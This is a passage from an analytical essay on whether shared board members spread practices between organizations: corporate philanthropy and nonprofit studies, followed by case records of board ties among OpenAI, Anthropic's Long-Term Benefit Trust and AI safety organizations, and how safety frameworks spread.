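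Ties between nonprofits have a similar problem. A generous company will have funded many of any nonprofit's partners and will probably give to that nonprofit too. The models adjusted for profits, which are a poor measure of generosity. They also treated the 14,850 pairs of companies and nonprofits as independent, a mistake Mizruchi avoided with permutation tests. Only about 3 percent of the pairs involved any gift in 1984. For both reasons, the very high statistical significance of the results means little.

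Ties mattered most when the company had given the nonprofit little or nothing before. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman concluded that companies imitate their peers when they lack experience, and that ties between nonprofits helped only with small and medium-sized gifts from new donors. The second conclusion seems to misread the estimates. They looked only at the interaction terms, which measure how much an effect differs between new and established donors and have to be added to the main effect. For large gifts to nonprofits with many funded partners, the main coefficient was 1.475 and the interaction changed it by only 0.098 in either direction, so the association was strong for both new and established donors.

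Ties still seem to have mattered somewhat less to established donors, perhaps because, like members of the Business Roundtable, they had other sources of information. But a company's earlier gift to a nonprofit also reflects the company's tastes and the nonprofit's appeal, so knowing about ties adds less to a prediction of its later giving.

In *An urban grants economy revisited* (1997), Galaskiewicz compared corporate giving in 1979–81 and 1987–89. The pattern was fairly stable, with no sign that chief executives' social networks had become less important to giving.

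### Direct contact or similar position

People can also behave alike because they occupy similar positions in a network. Two giving officers who have never met may know the same five colleagues at other companies. The two officers hear much the same gossip, and they may watch each other as rivals. Sociologists call such people structurally equivalent. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt 1987) contrasted structural equivalence with cohesion, in which people influence each other through direct contact.

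Galaskiewicz and Burt applied the distinction to the Twin Cities in *Interorganization Contagion in Corporate Philanthropy* (1991). They studied corporate giving officers' opinions of local nonprofits and found that officers in similar positions tended to agree, while direct contact added little. Galaskiewicz had found in 1985 that officers who knew each other tended to admire the same nonprofits. The 1991 result suggests this was largely because people who know each other usually have other contacts in common.

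The 1991 study concerns opinions rather than donations, and its ties are between employees who know each other rather than boards that share a director, so it provides little evidence about whether a director can persuade a board. It does show how a study that measures only direct ties could attribute agreement to those ties when it has another source.

The 1989 study also contains evidence of influence without contact. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman asked 26 local philanthropic leaders which nonprofits they recognized and valued. Companies gave more to the nonprofits that the leaders favored, but companies whose executives moved in the leaders' social circles were no more likely to do this than other companies. Personal requests from the leaders therefore probably don't explain the pattern. Companies may have respected the leaders' judgment from a distance, or the leaders may have favored nonprofits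 that everyone thought were good.

*Institutional Equivalence* (Marquis and Tilcsik, 2016) proposes another route that requires no tie between companies. It argues that a company's giving most closely follows that of companies that share both its industry and its hometown. Davis, by contrast, found that interlocked firms affected adoption of the poison pill, while other firms in the industry had no detectable effect. One reason for the difference may be that donations are meant to be seen. Concert programs list their sponsors, for example, so a shared director would add little information.

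### A charity norm in corporate boardrooms

Corporate directors who serve on charity boards might also bring charities' habits back to their companies. In *The Coercive Isomorphism Ripple Effect*, Krause, Wu and colleagues (2019) examined whether the "nonprofit starvation cycle" has such an influence. In this cycle, donors dislike overhead, so charities spend too little on staff training and computer systems. The charities then report low overhead, which confirms the donors' belief that a good charity needs very little.

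Krause and colleagues predicted that directors would carry this suspicion of overhead to their companies. Using data from 2010 to 2014, they found that companies with ties to nonprofits invested less in intangible assets, such as research and software. The relationship was strongest when powerful directors held the ties and in industries that invest heavily in intangibles. They also found that the ties ultimately reduced the companies' value.

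The result for powerful directors is some evidence of influence, because a director's power should matter less if a nonprofit tie only indicates that the company was already frugal. The industry result is less informative, since companies that spend more have more to cut. Selection could still explain much of the association. Charities may prefer to recruit powerful directors from large, mature companies, which often have less reason to invest in new products. Such a company could also be losing value for reasons unrelated to charities.

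This is nevertheless the clearest case of a nonprofit tie that seems to transmit a practice rather than money. But the practice changed at the company, so the study does not show that nonprofits copy each other.

### Whether ties help nonprofits win grants

Most research on ties between nonprofits is about whether those ties bring in money. In *Interlocking Boards of Trustees and Grant Acquisition Among Homeless Service Organizations* (2013), Esparza and Jeon studied 523 organizations that help homeless people. Using interlocks from 1999 and 2003, they found that interlocked organizations were more likely to receive their first grant in 2006. They attribute this to information and legitimacy, since a director may know which grants are available and a respected name may reassure the funder.

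Because these were first grants, the organizations could not have attracted their well-connected directors by winning earlier ones. But an organization that has decided to grow may recruit experienced directors one year and start applying for grants a few years later, in which case the tie would precede the grant without causing it.

Faulk, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Network Connections and Competitively Awarded Funding*, studied 402 nonprofits and 68 foundations in one metropolitan area. Nonprofits with more connections, and with ties to high-status organizations, did better at winning foundation grants. Past grants and the nonprofit's finances accounted for part of the association, which is hard to interpret because causation could run either way. Adjusting for past grants hides some of the ties' effect if the ties produced those grants, but leaving them out overstates that effect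 if the grants attracted prominent directors.

Foundations differ in how they choose whom to fund, which could help show whether a shared director helps a nonprofit through information or favoritism. In *International Grantmaking by American Foundations*, Tremblay-Boire (2015) expected family foundations to choose grantees informally through social connections, and larger independent foundations to rely more on formal evaluation. A director who mainly helps a nonprofit write a better application should be useful at both kinds of foundation, while one who mainly asks friends for a favor should help much more at family foundations.

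A nonprofit can win a grant without changing what it does, so winning one is not transmission in the sense used for companies. But grant money can produce behavior that looks copied. Suppose a foundation requires its grantees to have an outside audit. A director of one grantee joins the board of a second nonprofit and introduces it to the foundation, and the second nonprofit wins a grant and starts having audits. The shared director caused the change by giving the nonprofit access to a funder, not by persuading its board that audits were a good idea. The banks in Mizruchi's study may have had a similar effect on the companies that borrowed from them.

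Board ties can also produce partnerships. *How does a board of directors influence within‐ and cross‐sector nonprofit collaboration?* (Ihm and Shumate, 2019) examines the role of directors in nonprofits' collaboration with each other and with other sectors. Partners that run a program together will come to share some practices, again without either deciding to imitate the other.

### When a business executive joins

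Wang and Elfenbein conducted the largest recent study of what a new director changes. They used American tax filings from 2010 to 2021 to find 5,442 nonprofits that added a business executive to the board after at least two years without one. They compared each with similar nonprofits that appointed new directors in the same year but never had an executive on the board, which removes any effect of simply having a new director.

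Contributions rose by about 12 percent relative to the comparison group. For a nonprofit that raises $500,000 a year, that is about $60,000, which a single wealthy director could donate. Revenue from services also rose, and by more when the executive was more senior. The director's own gifts don't explain this as easily, which suggests that some executives also brought managerial skill or useful contacts.

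The study includes a model of why donors might respond. A donor who gives an amount *d* perceives its impact as

impact = (*θ* − *κΔ*) × *d*

where *θ* is how much good the donor thinks each dollar does, *Δ* is the distance between the nonprofit's mission and the one the donor would prefer, and *κ* is how much the donor minds that distance. Suppose that an executive's arrival raises *θ* from 1 to 1.2, but also moves the mission away from two donors who had been happy with it, so that *Δ* rises from 0 to 0.1. For a donor with *κ* = 1, the perceived impact of a dollar rises to 1.1. For one with *κ* = 3, it falls to 0.9. The first donor has a reason to give more and the second to give less, even if the executive has changed nothing about how well the nonprofit works.

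Some practices did change. Overhead rose modestly as a share of spending, the highest-paid employees earned more, and the wording of mission statements shifted slightly. Companies worry less than charities about overhead, so executives may have brought a corporate attitude to spending into the nonprofits, the reverse of what Krause and colleagues found. But a nonprofit that raises more money may also hire a finance director because it now needs one. To show transmission, Wang and Elfenbein would have to find, for example, that nonprofits raised pay more when the new board member came from a company that paid its own managers unusually well.

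Selection is also the main concern with the fundraising result. A nonprofit that plans a large fundraising campaign has an obvious reason to recruit an executive, and matching on past finances cannot control for such plans. The study also includes only executives who stayed for at least two more years, which may favor appointments that went well. It counts as an executive anyone with a record of private-sector employment in the BoardEx database, so many of these appointments did not create an interlock with a company's board.

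Wang and Elfenbein cite a randomized experiment in which better governance made nonprofit healthcare providers more efficient and increased their measured social impact. This is good evidence that governance matters, but the experiment did not vary which organizations shared directors. They also cite Bloch and colleagues, who found better governance and higher donations at interlocked nonprofits. Well-run organizations probably find it easier to recruit experienced directors, so causation could run in either direction.

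### Charities that lobby for companies

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, a lobbying study by Changhyun Ahn, Joel Houston and Sehoon Kim, comes closest to a causal design. They found that companies whose directors served on charity boards could influence the charities to lobby in ways that helped those companies and others in their industries. The connected companies won more government contracts, and the connected charities received more grants and donations. Capital Research Center, an advocacy group, quotes the researchers as calling this a "dark money" channel, since donations to public charities are not publicly reported.

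The analysis includes a fixed effect for each company-charity pair, so it compares the same two organizations when they are connected and when they are not. Ahn, Houston and Kim also used changes in ties that resulted from directors leaving. If a hospital charity and a drug company had always wanted the same laws, the charity's lobbying should not depend on whether one of the company's directors currently sits on the charity's board.

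Director turnover is a weaker natural experiment than a director's death or 72nd birthday. A company that loses interest in a charity may withdraw its director and its donations at the same time, and the charity may then stop lobbying because it lost the money, not because it lost the director. Even so, turnover provides much better evidence than a correlation across organizations.

The exchange of money for lobbying points to representation. The charity has a financial reason to help the company, so it does not need to learn anything from the company or adopt its view of good policy. This is closer to the acquisitions Cai and Sevilir studied, where the buyer's executives sat on the target's board and the buyer paid less, than to the spread of the poison pill.

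### Which corporate findings have a counterpart

The nonprofit evidence matches some corporate findings better than others.

| Corporate finding | Nearest nonprofit evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Political activity spreads through shared directors | Charities lobby for companies whose directors sit on their boards | Counterpart, but money may be the reason |
| Ties matter less to those with other sources of information | Twin Cities companies relied less on ties for nonprofits they already funded | Partial counterpart, mostly not through board ties |
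| Directors in influential positions transmit more | Nonprofit ties had more effect on companies when powerful directors held them | Counterpart, but at companies |
| Direct ties predict behavior when similarity does not | Giving officers' opinions followed similar position more than contact | Tested and failed, but for employees' acquaintances |
| Boards adopt governance practices after interlocked boards do | Interlocked nonprofits have better governance on average | Untested, because nobody has traced a practice from board to board |
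| Organizations become less alike when a tie ends by accident | None | Untested |

The findings that matter most for transmission between nonprofits are untested. An adoption history like Davis's would not be hard to compile, because American nonprofits list their directors on their annual tax returns and report whether they have certain governance policies, such as one on conflicts of interest. But the early adoptions would be hard to interpret. Boland, Hogan and Johnson (2018) examined how often nonprofits adopted such policies in the year after the Internal Revenue Service began requiring them to disclose whether they had them. Two nonprofits that shared a director could both have adopted a policy that year in response to the new requirement, rather than because one influenced the other.

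Term limits might help researchers separate influence from selection. Many nonprofits make directors leave after a fixed number of years, often two terms of three years each. If a term limit forces a shared director off one board, the tie ends on a date that neither organization chose with a particular policy in mind. Researchers could then check whether the two nonprofits adopt fewer of the same policies afterward. As with Shi's retirement ages, the date the director reached the limit would be safer to use than the date of departure. A director who leaves the board may also stay on as a donor or adviser, in which case the comparison would understate the connection's influence.

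## Case records: board ties between AI labs and safety organizations

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and a trust elects most of the directors of its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since 2017, people from organizations that study the dangers of advanced AI, or fund such research, have held positions in both structures. Only about a dozen people have done so, far too few for the statistical methods researchers use on companies. But the record is good enough to ask whether a particular practice moved from one organization to another through a particular person.

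### Which ties count as interlocks

The corporate studies examined people who held voting seats on two boards at the same time. Few ties between labs and safety organizations fit that description. More often, a member of the lab's board works for a safety organization but doesn't sit on its board. That person could bring ideas to the lab, but has less power to carry the lab's practices back to the safety organization.

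An observer attends a board's meetings and can usually speak, but has no vote. Observers hear much of the same private information as directors and can try to persuade them, so an observer seat could also transmit a practice. The antitrust agencies took a similar view in their argument about titles in the Musk lawsuit. Studies based on lists of directors usually leave observers out, so nobody knows how much less influence a tie has without a vote.

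A trustee at Anthropic helps elect directors but does not sit on the board. To bring in a practice from another organization, the trustee would have to choose a director who favors it or persuade the company's managers directly. The corporate studies did not measure such ties. The closest parallel is an investment fund that places its partners on the boards of companies it invests in.

A past job can spread a practice from one organization to another, but it is not an interlock, even if the person later joins a board elsewhere. Paul Christiano led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2022 it was publishing research on the same method. Christiano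 became an Anthropic trustee only in 2023, so the method cannot have reached Anthropic through his trusteeship. The founders' own experience and OpenAI's published papers are enough to explain how it did.

### A funder on OpenAI's board

Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. He ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that funded much of the early work on AI safety. His seat came with a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy said at the time that he would help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. This was a clear case of representation, since Karnofsky, like the bank officers in Pennings's review, was there partly to look after what his organization had funded.

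Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. Researchers usually have to infer selection from indirect evidence, but here the funder disclosed the earlier ties itself. Because these ties existed before the two organizations shared a director, any similarity in their views on the dangers of AI in 2018 may not have come from the board seat.

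The charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, about a year after Karnofsky joined its board, may reflect his influence. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project, and to help it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. There is no public evidence that the idea came from Karnofsky. A funder worried about a race between developers would have welcomed the promise, but so would several of OpenAI's own researchers. Open Philanthropy also had no such policy to pass on, since it didn't build AI.

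He left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI, and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

### Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined OpenAI's board in 2018. By 2023 she also had an adjunct post at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, a British charity that housed several effective altruism projects. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

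Helen Toner joined the board in September 2021. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy had paid to set up, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. She and McCauley served on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Britain.

Only McCauley's position at Effective Ventures was an ordinary interlock, because she was a full member of both boards. Davis would not have counted the RAND and CSET posts, which were jobs, or the advisory board, which did not govern the organization it advised. News reports tend to call all of these positions "ties", which makes the distinction easy to miss.

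### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned four days later, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes. Toner and McCauley cast two of them. The other two came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo had come to the board from a safety organization, so the vote does not fit very well with some accounts' description of the dismissal as a coup by people from the AI safety movement. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 without being replaced, and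 on a board of nine the same four people would have been a minority.

#### The dispute over Toner's paper

The best-documented link between an outside post and the events of that month is *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner wrote at CSET with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published in October 2023. It discusses how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable, and argues that a promise is more credible if whoever made it would lose something by breaking it or has already given something up to keep it. Its example is Anthropic, which gave up an early lead by holding back its Claude model until another company had released something similar. The paper contrasts this with the rush that ChatGPT's launch appeared to have caused among competitors.

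According to The New York Times, Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper, and that criticism from a director was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic research. She said in 2024 that Altman had then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that Altman admitted he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director, but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board.

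The paper therefore contributed to the conflict, but probably because of how Altman responded to it, not because of its contents. If he misrepresented one director's opinion to another, the directors had reason to distrust him whatever they thought about the pace of AI development.

#### Whether safety was the reason

Fortune reports that the board acted partly because of concerns about safety. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review found the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a disagreement over AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for OpenAI's new board, which published only a summary, so the finding calls for some caution, although it agrees with the old board's original statement.

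The two explanations are also closer than they seem. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. A director could distrust him for that reason without holding any particular view on how fast OpenAI should release its models.

#### What the outside posts contributed

No practice in this episode can be traced from CSET, RAND or Effective Ventures to OpenAI. None of the three had set an example by dismissing its own chief executive in a comparable dispute. The practice Toner was most likely to pass on was Anthropic's policy of holding back a model, which she knew as a researcher and had praised in print, but OpenAI did not adopt it.

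In the nearest corporate parallel, Chen and colleagues found that directors judge a chief executive against the other companies they know. Toner had publicly compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. But Chen and colleagues studied share returns at companies where the director held a seat, and Toner had no seat at Anthropic. At most, the case suggests that an outside post gave one director a standard of comparison and a place to publish the comparison.

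### Paul Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Christiano to its board.

He has a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board and sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at both the company and the nonprofit. On the company's board he is only a non-voting observer, according to the Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards as a director, a small error that would lead a researcher to record two voting seats instead of one.

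The committee seat probably carries more influence than a vote on the company's board. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The corporate evidence on audit committees also suggests that such seats matter.

#### His government post

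Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. When he joined the Foundation, he was also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. This is not a board interlock, because CAISI is a government office and he is an adviser there, but the conflict of interest is sharper than in most interlocks because CAISI evaluates the Foundation's products.

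The Foundation announced that in his government job he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal also keeps him from judging the models of OpenAI's competitors, where an OpenAI director would have an equally obvious conflict of interest.

Recusal limits his decisions at CAISI, but he keeps the knowledge he gained there. He may have learned how other labs test their models, which could help him recognize a weakness in OpenAI's procedures. In the corporate theory, shared directors carry this kind of private information between firms. Much of what he learned at CAISI presumably belongs to OpenAI's rivals or to the government, and confidentiality rules should stop him from passing it on. He can still use the general judgment he gained from the work.

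#### His own account

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He did not think OpenAI or the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He roughly estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

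In the statement, he also says developers should strengthen their safeguards, slow down where necessary, publish evidence about risks, and work toward shared standards. It records his views before he had attended many meetings, so anyone who later studies his influence can check whether OpenAI adopted practices he already favored.

It would still be hard to credit him with the change. In the same statement, he endorsed a recent essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the dangers of letting AI rapidly improve itself. So some of OpenAI's leaders already shared part of his view and may have wanted him on the board for that reason. Through December 2026, no change at OpenAI can be traced to him. This is weak evidence that he had no influence, because only three months had passed and most of the effects in Shi's study took up to a year to appear.

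### Why the Foundation and the company are a special case

The OpenAI Foundation is the parent of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. It appoints and can remove every director of the company, and it holds a 26 percent stake. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. A database of shared directors would show this parent-subsidiary relationship as a very strong interlock.

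Suppose the Foundation's board adopts a rule on testing in March and the company adopts the same rule in April. An adoption history could not show whether the shared directors transmitted the rule, because the Foundation could get the same result without them by replacing a company board that refused. The Foundation's control accounts for both the shared directors and the similar behavior, so the case is not evidence about whether shared directors transmit behavior between organizations that are free to ignore each other.

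The overlap instead raises the question of whether the Foundation can restrain a company that many of its directors also govern. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the new arrangement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit might have done little more than give away money. But she worried that directors who serve on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

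OpenAI has partly addressed this by keeping some people off the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano has no vote at the company. Having fewer interlocks helps here because a director who serves only the Foundation has no second duty to weigh against the first, though he depends more on others to tell him what the company is doing. An observer seat like Christiano's is a reasonable compromise, since it gives him that information without the second duty.

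### How Anthropic's Trust elects directors

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as the company's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that has almost no financial value but lets the trustees elect directors. At first they could elect one of the five directors, then two, then three. The board has since grown to seven, of whom the trustees can elect four.

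The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may refuse on limited grounds such as customer confidentiality. They also receive notice before certain major actions.

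Anthropic described the Trust in 2023 as an experiment and did not expect it to intervene in everyday business. Its purpose was to give directors a reason to consider the public in extreme situations, for example when caution about a dangerous model would mean losing the company's lead. The trustees would influence the company's behavior by electing directors and giving advice, not by voting on whether to release a model.

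### From safety researchers to public figures

The table lists everyone who served as a trustee between 2023 and October 2026.

| Trustee | Main outside post on joining | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
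| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution, former Federal Reserve chair | Since July 2026 |
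| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist at Harvard University | Since October 2026 |

In 2023 the Trust was clearly connected to AI safety. Christiano ran a research organization in the field, RAND was expanding its work on AI, and Effective Ventures housed projects that tried to reduce AI risks. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. By the time Robinson left, he was running the Centre for Effective Altruism (Anthropic, 2026).

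None of the four trustees in October 2026 ran an organization devoted mainly to AI safety. Fontaine's think tank works on national security, and Stubbs advises the government on science and defense. Bernanke's announced role includes helping with Anthropic's research on how AI affects the economy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' main occupations seem to support that conclusion, although someone without a background in AI can still insist that a company keep its promises.

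The original Trust was also indirectly connected to OpenAI's board. In the fall of 2023 McCauley worked for RAND, which Matheny ran, and Toner worked at CSET, which Matheny had founded. McCauley had been a trustee of the British branch of Effective Ventures, while Robinson ran the American one. Nobody held a position at both labs, but the labs were clearly recruiting from the same small community, where people already knew each other and broadly agreed about the risks. If both labs adopted the same safety practice that year, the common background of the people they chose would explain it at least as well as anything that passed between the boards.

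### Whom the Trust elected

The trustees used their power to put business executives on the board, rather than people from safety organizations. Shah credited Bahl and Robinson with helping to appoint Jay Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, followed in early 2026. In April the Trust elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic said his appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority.

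Some of these directors have ordinary interlocks. Narasimhan is also on the University of Chicago's board of trustees and the board of the American drug industry's trade association. Under Davis's method, both would count as ties for Anthropic's board, and Narasimhan would add none to a safety organization. The connection people usually have in mind runs from safety organizations to the Trust's trustees, and from them to the directors they chose, who were experienced executives.

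The short-lived majority ended when Kreps resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty in late October, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post analyzing the company's certificate of incorporation, points out that the chief executive could break a tie. For at least five months, then, the Trust had the right to a majority but hadn't used it, and Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly. There is no sign that the board split this way.

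### What the S-1 filing changed

Outsiders knew little about the Trust's powers until shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, the company filed its S-1, the document US law requires before a public offering.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's authorized members but has no vote on other shareholder matters. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote on those matters through a single Class F share, which also lets them elect the remaining three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that selling more shares cannot dilute this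 power. It ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the share. Public investors, whose shares began trading on November 19, cannot outvote the founders if most of the founders agree.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Trust has enough power to elect directors that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules. Such companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

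This matters because the Trust's power over one of its four directors is limited, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the Trust nominates someone for this "designated" director's seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote.

If the trustees lost confidence in management and wanted to replace all four of their directors, they could replace three by themselves, but the decision on the fourth could go to the employees. Employees may side with a chief executive against a board, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The founders elect the other three directors, so in an open conflict the Trust can be certain of choosing only three of the seven, and the employees could decide who has the majority. Mowshowitz therefore reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together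 overrule the Trust.

Even an unchallenged majority would not let the trustees run the company, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Two of the directors they elected, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in late October. The Trust's choices are most likely to affect how Anthropic handles a dangerous model through that committee, but neither man came from an organization with AI safety practices he could bring to Anthropic.

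No practice at Anthropic can be traced through a trustee. Safety frameworks, the labs' published rules for handling dangerous models, are the most promising candidate because Christiano was a trustee when Anthropic adopted its first one in 2023. The rest of the record consists of appointments and general statements that the trustees advise the company.

### Independence and expertise

Critics question two kinds of independence, the first being that of the people who are supposed to restrain the lab. Anthropic chose the first trustees itself, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Only Shah remains from the original group, but the others were chosen by trustees the company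 picked or by those trustees' successors.

Cuéllar's departure is a more concrete reason for concern. He left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Barring trustees from owning shares does little to keep them independent if they can move straight into a senior job at the company. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient because he expected a job there. But a trustee who hopes for one has a reason not to anger the managers who would offer it, and the remaining trustees have now seen that such a move is possible.

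Board ties could also make safety organizations less independent of the labs. In 2023 a team at ARC tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic while ARC's founder was helping to choose Anthropic's directors. Even if the tests were fair, outsiders had to take that on trust. The team became a separate organization, METR, at the end of that year. A think tank whose head advises a lab may also hesitate to criticize it. Toner's case is evidence both ways, because she published criticism while she was a director, but the chief executive then tried to have her removed.

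However, a board that knows little about AI cannot easily challenge engineers who tell it that a model is safe. Taylor cited Christiano's technical judgment and his work on standards in government when welcoming him. Few people have that experience without having worked for a lab, a safety organization or the government, so a rule against all such ties would exclude most of the people best able to do the job. Morley and colleagues make a related case for the Trust, whose members can demand information that an outside critic would never see.

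Directors can also be too independent. A critic quoted in Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure to that of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors were hard to remove and could do great damage to its parent company, Unilever. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but the dismissal lasted less than a week, so being hard to remove on paper did not help them much.

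Expertise is a stronger argument for Christiano than for the current trustees, because he knows the subject and sits on a committee that can stop a release. The main argument against him is his government job, which he could give up. The Trust's greater weakness is that its members depend on a company they may later work for, and that its majority may fail in the kind of dispute it exists to settle. Both judgments are about incentives and formal powers. Aprill pointed out that it is hard to know how well a company governs itself when it has to publish so little. A committee that quietly persuades managers to delay a model may leave no public record.

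## Testing the idea on one practice: how AI safety frameworks spread

Directors and trustees mostly work in private, but a lab's safety framework is a public, dated document. In it, the lab commits to what it will do if its models become dangerous. For example, the lab might promise to test whether each new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that could until the safeguards are strong enough.

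The idea for AI safety frameworks came from ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the nonprofit METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer specifies which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop building or releasing stronger models. The developer should also commit to particular tests and let outsiders check that it keeps its commitments.

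### Twelve adopters in 18 months

Anthropic (2023) adopted the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework the following May (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Meta (2025) and the Abu Dhabi company G42 published theirs within three days of each other.

| Developer | First framework |
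|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 |
| Magic | By August 2024 |
| Meta | February 3, 2025 |
| G42 | February 6, 2025 |
| Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | By March 2025 |

The dates for Magic and the last six companies are the latest possible ones, taken from successive editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some of these companies may have published months earlier. METR still counted twelve adopters in December 2025, although several had revised their frameworks by then.

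### A trustee who helped develop the idea

Anthropic adopted its framework a week before ARC Evals published its description, so Anthropic can't have copied the published version. Anthropic wrote that it had followed the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and thanked ARC Evals for its advice and collaboration. Christiano, ARC's founder, was also one of Anthropic's trustees at the time. This is the adoption in which a seat at the lab is most likely to have mattered.

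But Christiano did not need a seat on the Trust to bring the idea to Anthropic. His organization was already advising Anthropic on the policy, and Anthropic's founders had worked with him at OpenAI. The Trust's formal role was small. Anthropic announced that its board had approved the policy and would have to consult the trustees before changing it. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, not the Trust, with inspiring the approach.

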